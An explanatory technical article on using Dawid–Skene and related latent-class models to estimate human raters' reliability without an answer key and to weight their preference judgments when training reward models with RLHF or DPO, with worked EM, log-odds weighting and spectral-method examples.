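# Dawid–Skene and latent-class estimates of rater reliability as weights in reward learning

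## Why would anyone weight raters when training a reward model?

A language model that has only learned to continue text will give plausible answers, but they may still be useless, false or offensive. Companies that build AI chatbots therefore rely on people's judgments to shape how the model answers. Most people can say which of two answers is better, even though few could write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Raters (much of the literature calls them annotators, labelers or workers) make these comparisons, and their choices become training data.

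Raters differ in care, knowledge, taste and sometimes motive, but ordinary training counts everyone's answers equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates how often each of several observers errs, using only their answers and no answer key. A developer can turn such an estimate into a reliability weight, which sets how much a rater's answers count in training.

### From a choice to a trained model

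The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The language model writes two or more outputs for a prompt $x$, and a rater says which is better. The dataset stores the prompt with the preferred output $y_w$ and the rejected output $y_l$.

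A separate model, the reward model, learns from these records to give any output a single number, its score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores with choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better output a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training searches for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

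$$L(r)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

over the $N$ recorded comparisons. In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The scores in this stage come from the reward model alone, so errors that it absorbed from the comparisons can pass into the language model.

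*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that does without the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. For any reward $r$, the language model that earns the most reward after paying the penalty has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability with which a model writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

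$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Each comparison enters either loss with the same factor, $1/N$, and neither formula has a symbol for the rater. InstructGPT's loss differed slightly. Its raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the loss divides by the number of pairs, so the factor depended on the length of the ranking but not on who made it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) complain in *RE-PO* that an accidental misclick gets the same weight as a deliberate judgment.

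A misclick can also influence the model more than a correct answer does. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. If the model already gives the better output a 95 percent chance, a correct answer contributes 0.05 and a misclick contributes 0.95 in the other direction, so it takes nineteen correct answers to balance one misclick. If the dataset has only one answer per pair, those nineteen have to come from similar pairs.

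Purely random errors do limited harm. Suppose 90 percent of careful raters prefer output A to output B. The best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln 9$, about 2.2. If 30 percent of the answers come instead from people who click at random, A's share falls to 78 percent and the gap to about 1.3. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin. Errors that consistently favor B are more serious, because enough of them will reverse the ranking.

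### Pooling, voting and dropping

When several people have judged the same outputs, someone has to decide how to combine their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step between the raters' choices and the reward model. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the usual practice is to fit one reward model to the pooled judgments. If three raters split two to one, all three judgments go into the dataset, and the fitted preference also tends towards two to one.

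Majority vote keeps the most common answer and discards the rest. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that this assumes each item has a single true label, which disagreement obscures. Voting helps where that assumption holds. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and checked the raters against their own judgments. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common answer of three raters agreed 77 percent of the time. They still usually collected one answer per comparison, because three answers to one question cost as much as one answer to each of three questions.

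A majority vote also gives every rater equal weight, regardless of accuracy. Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time, two others are each right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of the three is right 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone.

Developers also screen raters and drop the poor ones. Ouyang and colleagues chose their roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT partly by a test, and many organisers include gold questions, which are comparisons whose answers they already know. The benefit of screening is uncertain. The screened InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the test reached 77.3 percent, though agreement is only a rough guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing raters, but found that excluding answers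 from workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. They also found it better to keep answers that raters gave with low confidence.

That result makes sense if a mediocre rater's labels still carry some information. Dropping a rater sets the weight to zero and keeping one sets it to one, but a rater who is right 60 percent of the time should get a weight in between, which reliability weighting allows. In the three-rater example, a vote that gave the best rater more weight than the other two combined would be right 90 percent of the time. In training, the reliability weight would replace $1/N$ in the loss.

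Some corrections for noise need no information about raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for DPO that assumes every answer had the same chance of being flipped and adjusts the loss accordingly. Reliability weights are worth the extra trouble only if raters differ in reliability and the data are sufficient to identify the better ones.

### What preference datasets record

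How much an analyst can learn about a dataset's raters depends on how many people answered the same comparison and whether the dataset identifies them. If several identified raters answered the same comparison, the analyst can compare their answers with each other. If raters are identified but each comparison has only one answer, the analyst can only check a rater against the reward model's own prediction, which may itself be wrong. If several people answered but aren't identified, the analyst can see which comparisons people disagree on but can't assess individual raters.

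The summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues are among the more useful for estimating rater reliability. Most of the 64,832 comparisons have only one rater's answer, but between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the organisers could measure how often each rater agreed with the others. MultiPref, a more recent preference dataset, identifies 227 raters in its training portion. PRISM, which gathered opinions from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, also lets researchers trace several scores to the same person.

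Other popular datasets include much less information about their raters. Cao and colleagues trained models on two datasets built from the prompts of UltraFeedback, a large collection whose original ratings came from an AI model. Neither dataset has any information about raters, so they had to treat all the answers as if one rater had given them. The reliability estimate is then only an average. If half the answers come from a rater who is right 95 percent of the time and half from one who is right 65 percent of the time, the pool looks like one rater who is right 80 percent of the time.

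It is even rarer for the same person to rate the same output twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this seldom happens in the most widely used datasets. Without repeats, nobody can check whether a rater who disagrees with the others is at least consistent.

### Error, sincere disagreement and strategy

Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive on a windowsill. Output A has two sentences, which advise giving it sun and watering it when the soil feels dry. Output B gives the same advice and adds a page on drainage, pruning and pests. Most raters choose B, but some are recorded as choosing A.

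One of these comes from a rater who thought B was better but pressed the wrong button, which is an error. Another rater read both outputs carefully and sincerely disagreed, choosing A because someone with a wilting plant wants a quick answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same case, in which one user prefers the detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. A further rater also thought B was better, but earns a bonus for matching the other raters and chose A because they expected the others to favour short answers. This is strategy, where a rater chooses an answer for its effect on their pay or influence, or on the trained model.

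A misclick, a real preference for short answers, and a choice made to earn a bonus can all leave the same record, "A preferred to B", but they call for different treatment. Discounting the misclick brings the data closer to what raters think, while discounting the rater who likes short answers removes a real preference. The choice made to earn a bonus is harder to handle because it was a response to the rules, and raters will answer differently if the rules change. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists strategic annotation among the reasons why choices may not reveal preferences, and suggests weighting annotations by estimated quality or consistency as one possible remedy. However, a rater who understands the weighting can also choose answers to increase their own weight.

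Whether a rating counts as an error or a disagreement depends partly on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, in which case a sincere preference for short answers is a mistake if the designers want long ones. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, in which case no outside standard can make them wrong. A model with one correct label for every comparison works fairly well for raters who extend the designers' judgment or give evidence about a fact, but badly for representatives of the public.

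Some answers don't reflect a preference. People asked for an opinion often make one up to be cooperative, and Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is reasonable to treat such answers as error, because giving them a low weight doesn't suppress a real view. However, Ghafouri and colleagues caution that judgments people form on the spot can still contain some signal.

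### How often raters disagree

Published figures for "noise" in preference data range from about 1 percent to 60 percent, largely because researchers count different things. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to look for labels that disagreed with a classifier's predictions in five public datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves by giving similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports how often human choices contradicted the known reward for simulated robot hands.

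| Source | Data | What counts as disagreement or noise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Two raters choose differently | 28% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT training raters | Two raters choose differently | 27.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab flags the sample | 1.4% |
| | HelpSteer | same | 3.6% |
| | UltraFeedback | same | 6.1% |
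| | HH-RLHF | same | 39.0% |
| | SHP | same | 47.8% |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | PRISM | One rater's scores differ by 15 points or more | 19.9% |
| | PluriHarms | same | 35.7% |
| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | Two robot-hand datasets | Choice contradicts the known reward | 60% and 55% |

The Cleanlab figures deserve the most caution. Nobody checked the flagged samples against a correct answer, and a classifier will also make mistakes on close comparisons and on the choices of people with minority tastes. The robot-hand figures can be compared with a known reward, but clicking at random would produce a rate of 50 percent, so a rate of 60 percent suggests the raters were judging by something other than the reward.

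Self-contradiction is better evidence of error than disagreement with other raters, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. But the self-contradiction figure for PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, is too high because it includes pairs of prompts that differ in meaning and should get different scores. On the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, about 29 percent of the ratings were more than 15 points apart. The inconsistent raters also rated content as less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

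Cao and colleagues cite a range of 20 to 40 percent for preference pairs that are "corrupted or inconsistent". That phrase covers both rater error and sincere disagreement, which an agreement rate alone can't distinguish. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every comparison has one correct answer and each rater independently finds it with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so $p$ is about 0.84 and each rater errs about one time in six. But two raters picked at random would agree just as often if nobody erred and, on every pair, about 84 percent of raters sincerely preferred one output and 16 percent the other.

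## How does the Dawid–Skene model infer the truth and the error rates together?

The one-in-six error rate for InstructGPT's raters is an average that assumes they are all equally accurate. To weight raters differently, a developer has to estimate a separate error rate for each one, usually without an answer key.

Dawid and Skene designed their model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unknown. Their data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form about each of 45 patients before surgery and graded the patient's health on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded each form once, giving seven grades per patient and 315 in all.

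Dawid and Skene needed the true grades to count each anaesthetist's errors, and they needed the error rates to infer each patient's most probable true grade from the seven grades given. They had neither, but they could see how often the raters agreed. If raters make their mistakes independently, two accurate raters will agree more often than two careless ones, so a rater who often agrees with the rest is probably accurate.

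### Class proportions and confusion matrices

In the model, each item $i$ (a patient, or a pair of outputs) has one true label out of $K$ possible ones. Nobody observes it, so it is a latent label. The model has two kinds of unknown number. The class proportion $q_k$ is the share of items whose latent label is $k$. The confusion matrix $c^{(j)}$ describes rater $j$: the entry $c^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ is the probability that this rater answers $\ell$ when the latent label is $k$. Suppose the second row of an anaesthetist's matrix reads 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0. This anaesthetist recognises a patient of true grade 2 eight times out of ten, and is one grade too low or too high once each. (Some software swaps rows and columns: Toloka puts the latent labels in the columns.)

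The model also needs conditional independence. Once the latent label is given, one rater's answer carries no further information about another's, so the probabilities of their answers multiply. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer to item $i$, the probability of the whole dataset is

$$L(q,c)=\prod_{i}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\prod_{j}c^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}.$$

The inner product is the probability of the raters' answers to item $i$ if its latent label is $k$. The sum adds these probabilities over the possible labels, weighting each by how common the label is, and the outer product multiplies the results across items. If a rater skipped an item, the factor for that rater and item drops out, so the raters need not all judge the same items. Fitting the model means finding the proportions and matrices that maximize $L$.

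Dawid and Skene had only 315 grades from which to estimate 63 numbers for the anaesthetists. Each matrix has four rows with three free entries each, so the five raters' matrices have 60 free entries in total, and the class proportions add three more.

### The E-step and the M-step

The sum inside the product makes $L$ hard to maximise directly. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm instead alternates between two easy calculations.

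The E-step takes the current proportions and matrices as correct and applies Bayes' rule to each item. It gives the probability $t_{ik}$ that item $i$ has latent label $k$:

$$t_{ik}=\frac{q_k\prod_j c^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m}q_m\prod_j c^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The M-step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates the proportions and matrices by counting:

$$q_k=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i t_{ik},\qquad c^{(j)}_{k\ell}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=\ell}t_{ik}}{\sum_i t_{ik}},$$

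where $I$ is the number of items and both sums in the second formula cover only the items that rater $j$ answered. The counts are fractional. If an item has label A with probability 0.8, a rater who answered A gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and blame for 0.2 of an error.

The algorithm commonly starts from the share of votes that each label received, then repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called it "a slow but sure way" of finding the estimates. No round can lower $L$, but from a poor start the algorithm may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

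Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that some of Dawid and Skene's 1979 estimates are probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are implausible for human judges. Small samples make such estimates likely. With 45 patients and four grades, there are on average only about eleven patients per grade, so an anaesthetist who graded each form once could easily make no errors on patients of one grade, and the model would then estimate that anaesthetist's error rate for that grade as zero.

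### From accuracy to weight

For a choice between two outputs, A and B, the one-coin model reduces each rater's confusion matrix to a single number, $p_j$. This is the probability that rater $j$ is right, and it is the same whichever output is better. Bayes' rule then gives the best weight for the rater.

If A is correct, rater $j$ answers A with probability $p_j$. If B is correct, the rater answers A with probability $1-p_j$. An answer of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by $p_j/(1-p_j)$, and an answer of B divides them by the same amount. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the factors from all the raters. Write $v_j=+1$ for an answer of A and $v_j=-1$ for an answer of B. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

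$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A correct}\mid v)}{P(\text{B correct}\mid v)}=\ln\frac{q_A}{q_B}+\sum_j v_j\,\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

When A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the first term is zero, leaving a weighted vote in which rater $j$ has weight $\ln\big(p_j/(1-p_j)\big)$. Under these assumptions, choosing the more probable label each time gives the fewest expected errors of any way of combining the answers.

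In the earlier example, the majority vote of three raters did worse than the best of them alone. Suppose the rater with accuracy 0.9 prefers A and the two with accuracy 0.6 prefer B. The weights are 2.20 for the first rater and 0.41 for each of the others. The total is $2.20-0.41-0.41\approx1.39$ in favour of A, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 that A is the better output, even though the majority chose B. Direct multiplication gives the same answer. The three votes have probability $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$ if A is better and $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$ if B is, a ratio of four to one.

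If votes were weighted by accuracy instead of log-odds, B would win by 1.2 to 0.9. With log-odds weights, it takes six raters with accuracy 0.6 to outvote one with accuracy 0.9. A rater who guesses at random has weight zero, and one who is right only 40 percent of the time has weight −0.41, so their vote for A is mild evidence for B.

The weight also grows without limit as the accuracy approaches 1, so a rater with an estimated accuracy of exactly 1 would have infinite weight and decide every comparison they took part in. Pullin and colleagues therefore recommend a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from a prior belief about each rater. Their default prior acts roughly like eight earlier answers, 60 percent of them correct. If we apply it to a one-coin rater who has given five answers, all correct, the estimated accuracy is $(5+4.8)/(5+8)\approx0.75$ and the weight is 1.1. After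 a hundred answers, all correct, the weight is about 3.5.

They also describe a hierarchical version, which estimates how accurate raters typically are and pulls each rater's matrix towards that pattern. In the simulations and examples that Pullin and colleagues cite, this version generally predicted labels better than the original model. It should be most useful for raters who have judged only a few comparisons.

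### A small example of EM

In the vote between the three raters, we assumed their accuracies were known. A small invented dataset shows how EM finds them. Three raters judge the same 100 pairs and all agree on 61. Rater 1 disagrees with both others on 7 pairs, rater 2 on 16, and rater 3 on 16.

EM starts here from the majority verdict. Rater 1 agrees with the majority on 93 pairs, and the other two raters agree with it on 84 each. Rater 1 disagreed with both of the others on 7 pairs. Because rater 1 appears more accurate than they do, the E-step raises the chance that rater 1 was right on those pairs from zero to 33 percent. The next M-step gives raters 2 and 3 less credit for those pairs, which makes rater 1's lone votes more credible in the following round.

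| Round | Estimated accuracy of rater 1 | Estimated accuracy of raters 2 and 3 | Chance that rater 1 is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.840 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.929 | 0.816 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.807 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.944 | 0.803 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.54 |

In the eighth round the estimate passes one half, so the more probable label for those 7 pairs switches from the majority's choice to rater 1's. A developer who keeps only the winning label would record these pairs as certain wins for rater 1's choice, even though its probability is only 0.54.

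### Comparisons and position bias

Preference datasets usually store a winner and a loser for each comparison. Dawid–Skene cannot estimate anything from data in that form, because every answer is "the winner is better". The meaning of each label must be fixed before the rater answers. One option is to name the outputs A and B arbitrarily. The one-coin model then fits naturally, because there is no reason for a rater to be better at recognising a good A than a good B. Another option is for the labels to record whether the rater judged the first or second output shown to be better. A full confusion matrix is then more informative, because it can capture some raters' tendency to favour a position on the screen.

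Suppose a rater chooses correctly 90 percent of the time when the first output is better, but only 70 percent of the time when the second is:

| Latent label | Rater chooses first | Rater chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second is better | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This rater is right 80 percent of the time overall, so the one-coin model would give every answer a weight of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. With the full matrix, the weight depends on the answer. The rater is three times as likely to choose "first" when the first output is better as when it isn't, so that choice gets a weight of $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The rater is seven times as likely to choose "second" when the second output is better as when it isn't, so that choice gets a weight of $\ln 7\approx1.95$. Answers that go against the rater's bias get more weight. A rater who always clicks on the first output has a matrix with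 two identical rows, so each answer gets zero weight.

The developer has to randomise the order for this to work. If a newer model's output always came first, a rater who liked that model's style would be indistinguishable from one who favoured the first position. With random order, each position holds the better output half the time, so even the raw counts show the bias. The rater in the table chooses "first" on 60 percent of comparisons, which is 10 points above half, and the gap between the two accuracies is twice that, or 20 points. The model needs the other raters' answers to determine whether the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.7 or 0.7 and 0.5, because both pairs are consistent with the same counts.

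When raters see the same pair in different orders, the analyst translates the latent label for each of them. "A is better" becomes "first is better" for a rater who saw A first, and "second is better" for a rater who saw B first. The dataset must therefore record the order in which each rater saw the outputs, including when the raters are language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) lists order and position effects, which lead models to favour items in certain slots, among the causes of unstable labels.

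### Difficult items and few answers

In the original model, a rater is equally accurate on every item with the same latent label, which is unrealistic for comparisons. Anyone can tell a helpful answer from gibberish, but two good answers may be hard to rank. A rater who happens to receive many close pairs will disagree with others more often and look unreliable.

GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds a number for each item. The probability that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

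$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ is right on item } i)=\sigma(a_j\,e_i),$$

where $a_j$ is the rater's ability, $e_i>0$ is the easiness of the item and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with ability 2.2 is right 90 percent of the time on an item of easiness 1, but only 61 percent of the time on an item of easiness 0.2. As $e_i$ approaches zero, everyone is reduced to guessing. An ability of zero describes a rater who guesses on everything, and a negative ability describes one who tends to choose the wrong label.

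Under GLAD, the log-odds weight of a vote is $a_j e_i$. All votes on an item share the factor $e_i$, so if both labels are equally likely beforehand, difficulty changes the model's confidence in the winning label but not which label wins. Difficulty matters more for the estimates of ability, because an error on a hard item lowers a rater's estimated ability less than an error on an easy one. EM still works, but the M-step needs a numerical search instead of counting.

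GLAD gives each rater one ability for both labels, so it can't represent position bias. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combine label-specific error rates with an item's difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily a rater can guess the answer. They argue that the original Dawid–Skene model misses features of real rating data, and that a classifier trained on its labels inherits the resulting bias. However, estimating the extra parameters requires more data, because two or three answers to an item give very little information about its difficulty.

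Raykar and colleagues (2010) used the content of the items instead. Their method trains a classifier at the same time as it estimates the raters' error rates. For a two-label problem, let $\phi_i$ be a list of measured features of item $i$ and $w$ a list of coefficients. The classifier gives the item a probability $\sigma(w\cdot\phi_i)$ of having the first label, and this probability takes the place of the fixed class proportion $q_k$. The E-step becomes

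$$\ln\frac{t_i}{1-t_i}=w\cdot\phi_i+\sum_j(\text{signed weight of rater } j\text{'s answer}),$$

where $t_i$ is the probability that item $i$ has the first label. The classifier's prediction enters the sum like the vote of one more rater. The M-step re-estimates each rater's accuracy on each label, and then fits the classifier to the probabilities $t_i$.

The classifier is particularly useful when most items have only one answer, because it can predict the label from similar items that other raters judged. The estimate is then only as good as the classifier. If its features leave out something that careful raters notice, those raters will appear to make errors whenever they are right about it. In reward learning, the reward model can take the classifier's place, so the scores and the error rates come from the same fit.

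### How much better than a vote?

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared Dawid–Skene with majority vote and with a simpler reliability-weighted vote that a company had used in production. The task was to say whether a product name belonged to a given category. Beskorovainyi simulated 12 raters and 1,500 items, half of them with the label "valid". Five raters were experts (accuracy 0.85–0.97), five were mediocre (0.58–0.72), and two were what Beskorovainyi calls adversarial (0.35–0.50).

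The simpler vote starts every rater with a weight of 1. After each item, raters who chose the winning label gain 0.1 and the others lose 0.1, and weights stay between 0 and 2. The table shows the share of labels each method recovered correctly, averaged over 60 runs.

| Simulated raters | Votes per item | Majority vote | Simple weighted vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
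| | 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| No adversarial raters | 3 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| | 7 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| More errors on "valid" items | 3 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| | 5 | 84.1% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| | 7 | 86.8% | 88.4% | 97.5% |

In the main simulation, Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by six to seven points, and with five votes per item it did better than majority vote did with seven. The simple weighted vote barely improved on majority vote because its weights are capped. A rater who agrees with the winning label 65 percent of the time gains an average of 0.03 in weight per vote and reaches the cap after about 33 votes. The median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre raters, whereas log-odds weights would be about 2.3 for a typical expert and 0.6 for a typical mediocre rater. Running through the data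 up to twenty times did not help the simple weighted vote, so its failure was not due to seeing each item only once.

Beskorovainyi attributes the gain to Dawid–Skene's estimate of a full error profile for each rater. That can't be the main reason in the first simulation, where each rater was equally accurate on both labels and could be fully described by a single accuracy. Most of the gain probably came from the unequal weights. Beskorovainyi suggests log-odds weights as a minimum improvement on the simple rule, but did not test them separately.

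The full error profile does matter in the last three rows, where every rater's accuracy was 10 points lower on "valid" items and 10 points higher on the rest. This resembles raters who all favour the same position on the screen and see the outputs in the same order. A majority vote can't remove a bias that every rater shares, however many votes are added. Dawid–Skene's lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

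These gains are close to a best case. The simulation followed the Dawid–Skene model's own assumptions that raters have fixed accuracies, every item has one correct label, items within a class are equally hard, and votes are independent of one another. Each rater also cast about 375 votes even in the smallest condition, which is plenty for estimating one or two error rates. People who misread the same ambiguous prompt in the same way would break the independence assumption, and a rater with only twenty votes would get a much less certain weight.

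The gains also shrank when Beskorovainyi trained classifiers on the recovered labels. With three votes per item, the most accurate classifier scored 0.956 on the $F_1$ measure, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms, when trained on majority labels. It scored 0.973 with Dawid–Skene labels and 0.997 with perfect ones. With seven votes, it scored 0.979 with majority labels and 0.992 with Dawid–Skene labels. For a weaker classifier that used only whole words, the choice of method changed the score by less than 0.01, because something other than noisy labels limited its accuracy.

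## When can reliability be recovered without an answer key?

EM recovered the accuracies of three raters from a count of who disagreed with whom. It took many rounds, but a short formula gives the same answer directly for the one-coin model. The formula also shows when and why agreement between raters provides information about their accuracy.

### Three raters, three agreement rates

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Let $c_{12}$ be twice the agreement rate minus one. It is 1 for raters who always agree, 0 for raters who agree half the time, and −1 for raters who never agree. A line of algebra gives

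$$c_{12}=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

A rater with accuracy $p$ has an edge over chance of $2p-1$, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This edge is 0 for a rater who guesses at random and 0.8 for a rater with accuracy 0.9.

One pair of raters is not enough to find either accuracy. A value of $c_{12}=0.48$ fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 0.98 and 0.75. A third rater adds one unknown and two more agreement rates. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels the edges of raters 2 and 3:

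$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Raters 1 and 2 then agree 74 percent of the time, raters 1 and 3 agree 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 agree 62 percent, so the values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For rater 1, the formula gives $0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.36 for rater 2 and 0.16 for rater 3, which means accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

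In the earlier EM example, rater 1 agreed with each of the others on 77 of the 100 pairs, and raters 2 and 3 agreed with each other on 68. The formula gives accuracies of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80 from these counts, the same values EM reached.

With real data the agreement rates are estimates, and the division can magnify their errors. If three raters each have accuracy 0.6, $c=0.04$ for every pair. With a hundred shared comparisons, the standard error of $c$ is about 0.1, so even its sign is uncertain. For this reason, *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) applies the formula to each rater using the two other raters whose answers are most strongly related to each other, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

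### Which side is right?

The formula gives the square of the edge, so the edge could be positive or negative. If every rater has accuracy 0.9, any two of them agree 82 percent of the time. If every correct label were flipped and every rater had accuracy 0.1, they would still agree 82 percent of the time. Every pattern of answers would also be just as probable, so more data can't distinguish the two cases.

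The agreement rates show how raters stand relative to one another. If $c_{12}$ is negative, one of the two raters is better than chance and the other is worse, but the rates don't show which. The analyst has to assume the answer, and a single such assumption settles the question for the whole group.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the raters' average accuracy is above chance. If the estimated average is below chance, their algorithm reflects every estimate to the other side of chance. Gao and Zhou (2013) make the same assumption in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) suggest a slightly different assumption, that most raters are better than chance. If three raters have accuracies of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, their average is 0.62 but two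 of them are worse than chance, so only the first assumption gives the right answer.

EM has the same ambiguity. Starting it from the vote shares resolves the ambiguity in favour of the majority, which is generally the larger camp if raters disagree sincerely. A few gold questions can replace the assumption that the majority is right, since they only have to settle that one fact.

### The spectral method

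With forty raters, the formula for each rater can use any of 741 pairs of partners, and each pair gives a slightly different estimate. The spectral method of Parisi and colleagues uses all the pairs at once.

The analyst codes each answer as +1 or −1 and computes the covariance between every two raters' answers. Covariance is safer than raw agreement. Two raters who always click on the first output agree every time and would look perfect in the three-rater formula, but their answers never vary, so their covariance is zero. Parisi and colleagues show that for two different raters $i$ and $j$ the covariance is

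$$q_{ij}=(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the average of rater $i$'s accuracies on the two labels, and $b$ is the share of items with label +1 minus the share with label −1. With balanced labels and one-coin raters, this is the same as $c_{ij}$.

Every entry of the covariance matrix is therefore a product of one number per rater, except on the diagonal, where each rater's variance stands. The method replaces the diagonal with values that fit the same pattern. It finds numbers $t_i$ for which $t_i+t_j$ comes closest to $\ln|q_{ij}|$ over all pairs, and sets the diagonal entries to $e^{2t_i}$. For the raters with accuracies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the result is

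$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48&0.32\\0.48&0.36&0.24\\0.32&0.24&0.16\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}=1.16\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without changing its proportions, and the leading eigenvector is the one it stretches most. Here the leading eigenvector contains the raters' edges. Without the correction, the matrix's diagonal entries would all be 1 and the raters would look too similar. The eigenvector's second and third entries would be 95 and 78 percent of the first, instead of the correct 75 and 50 percent.

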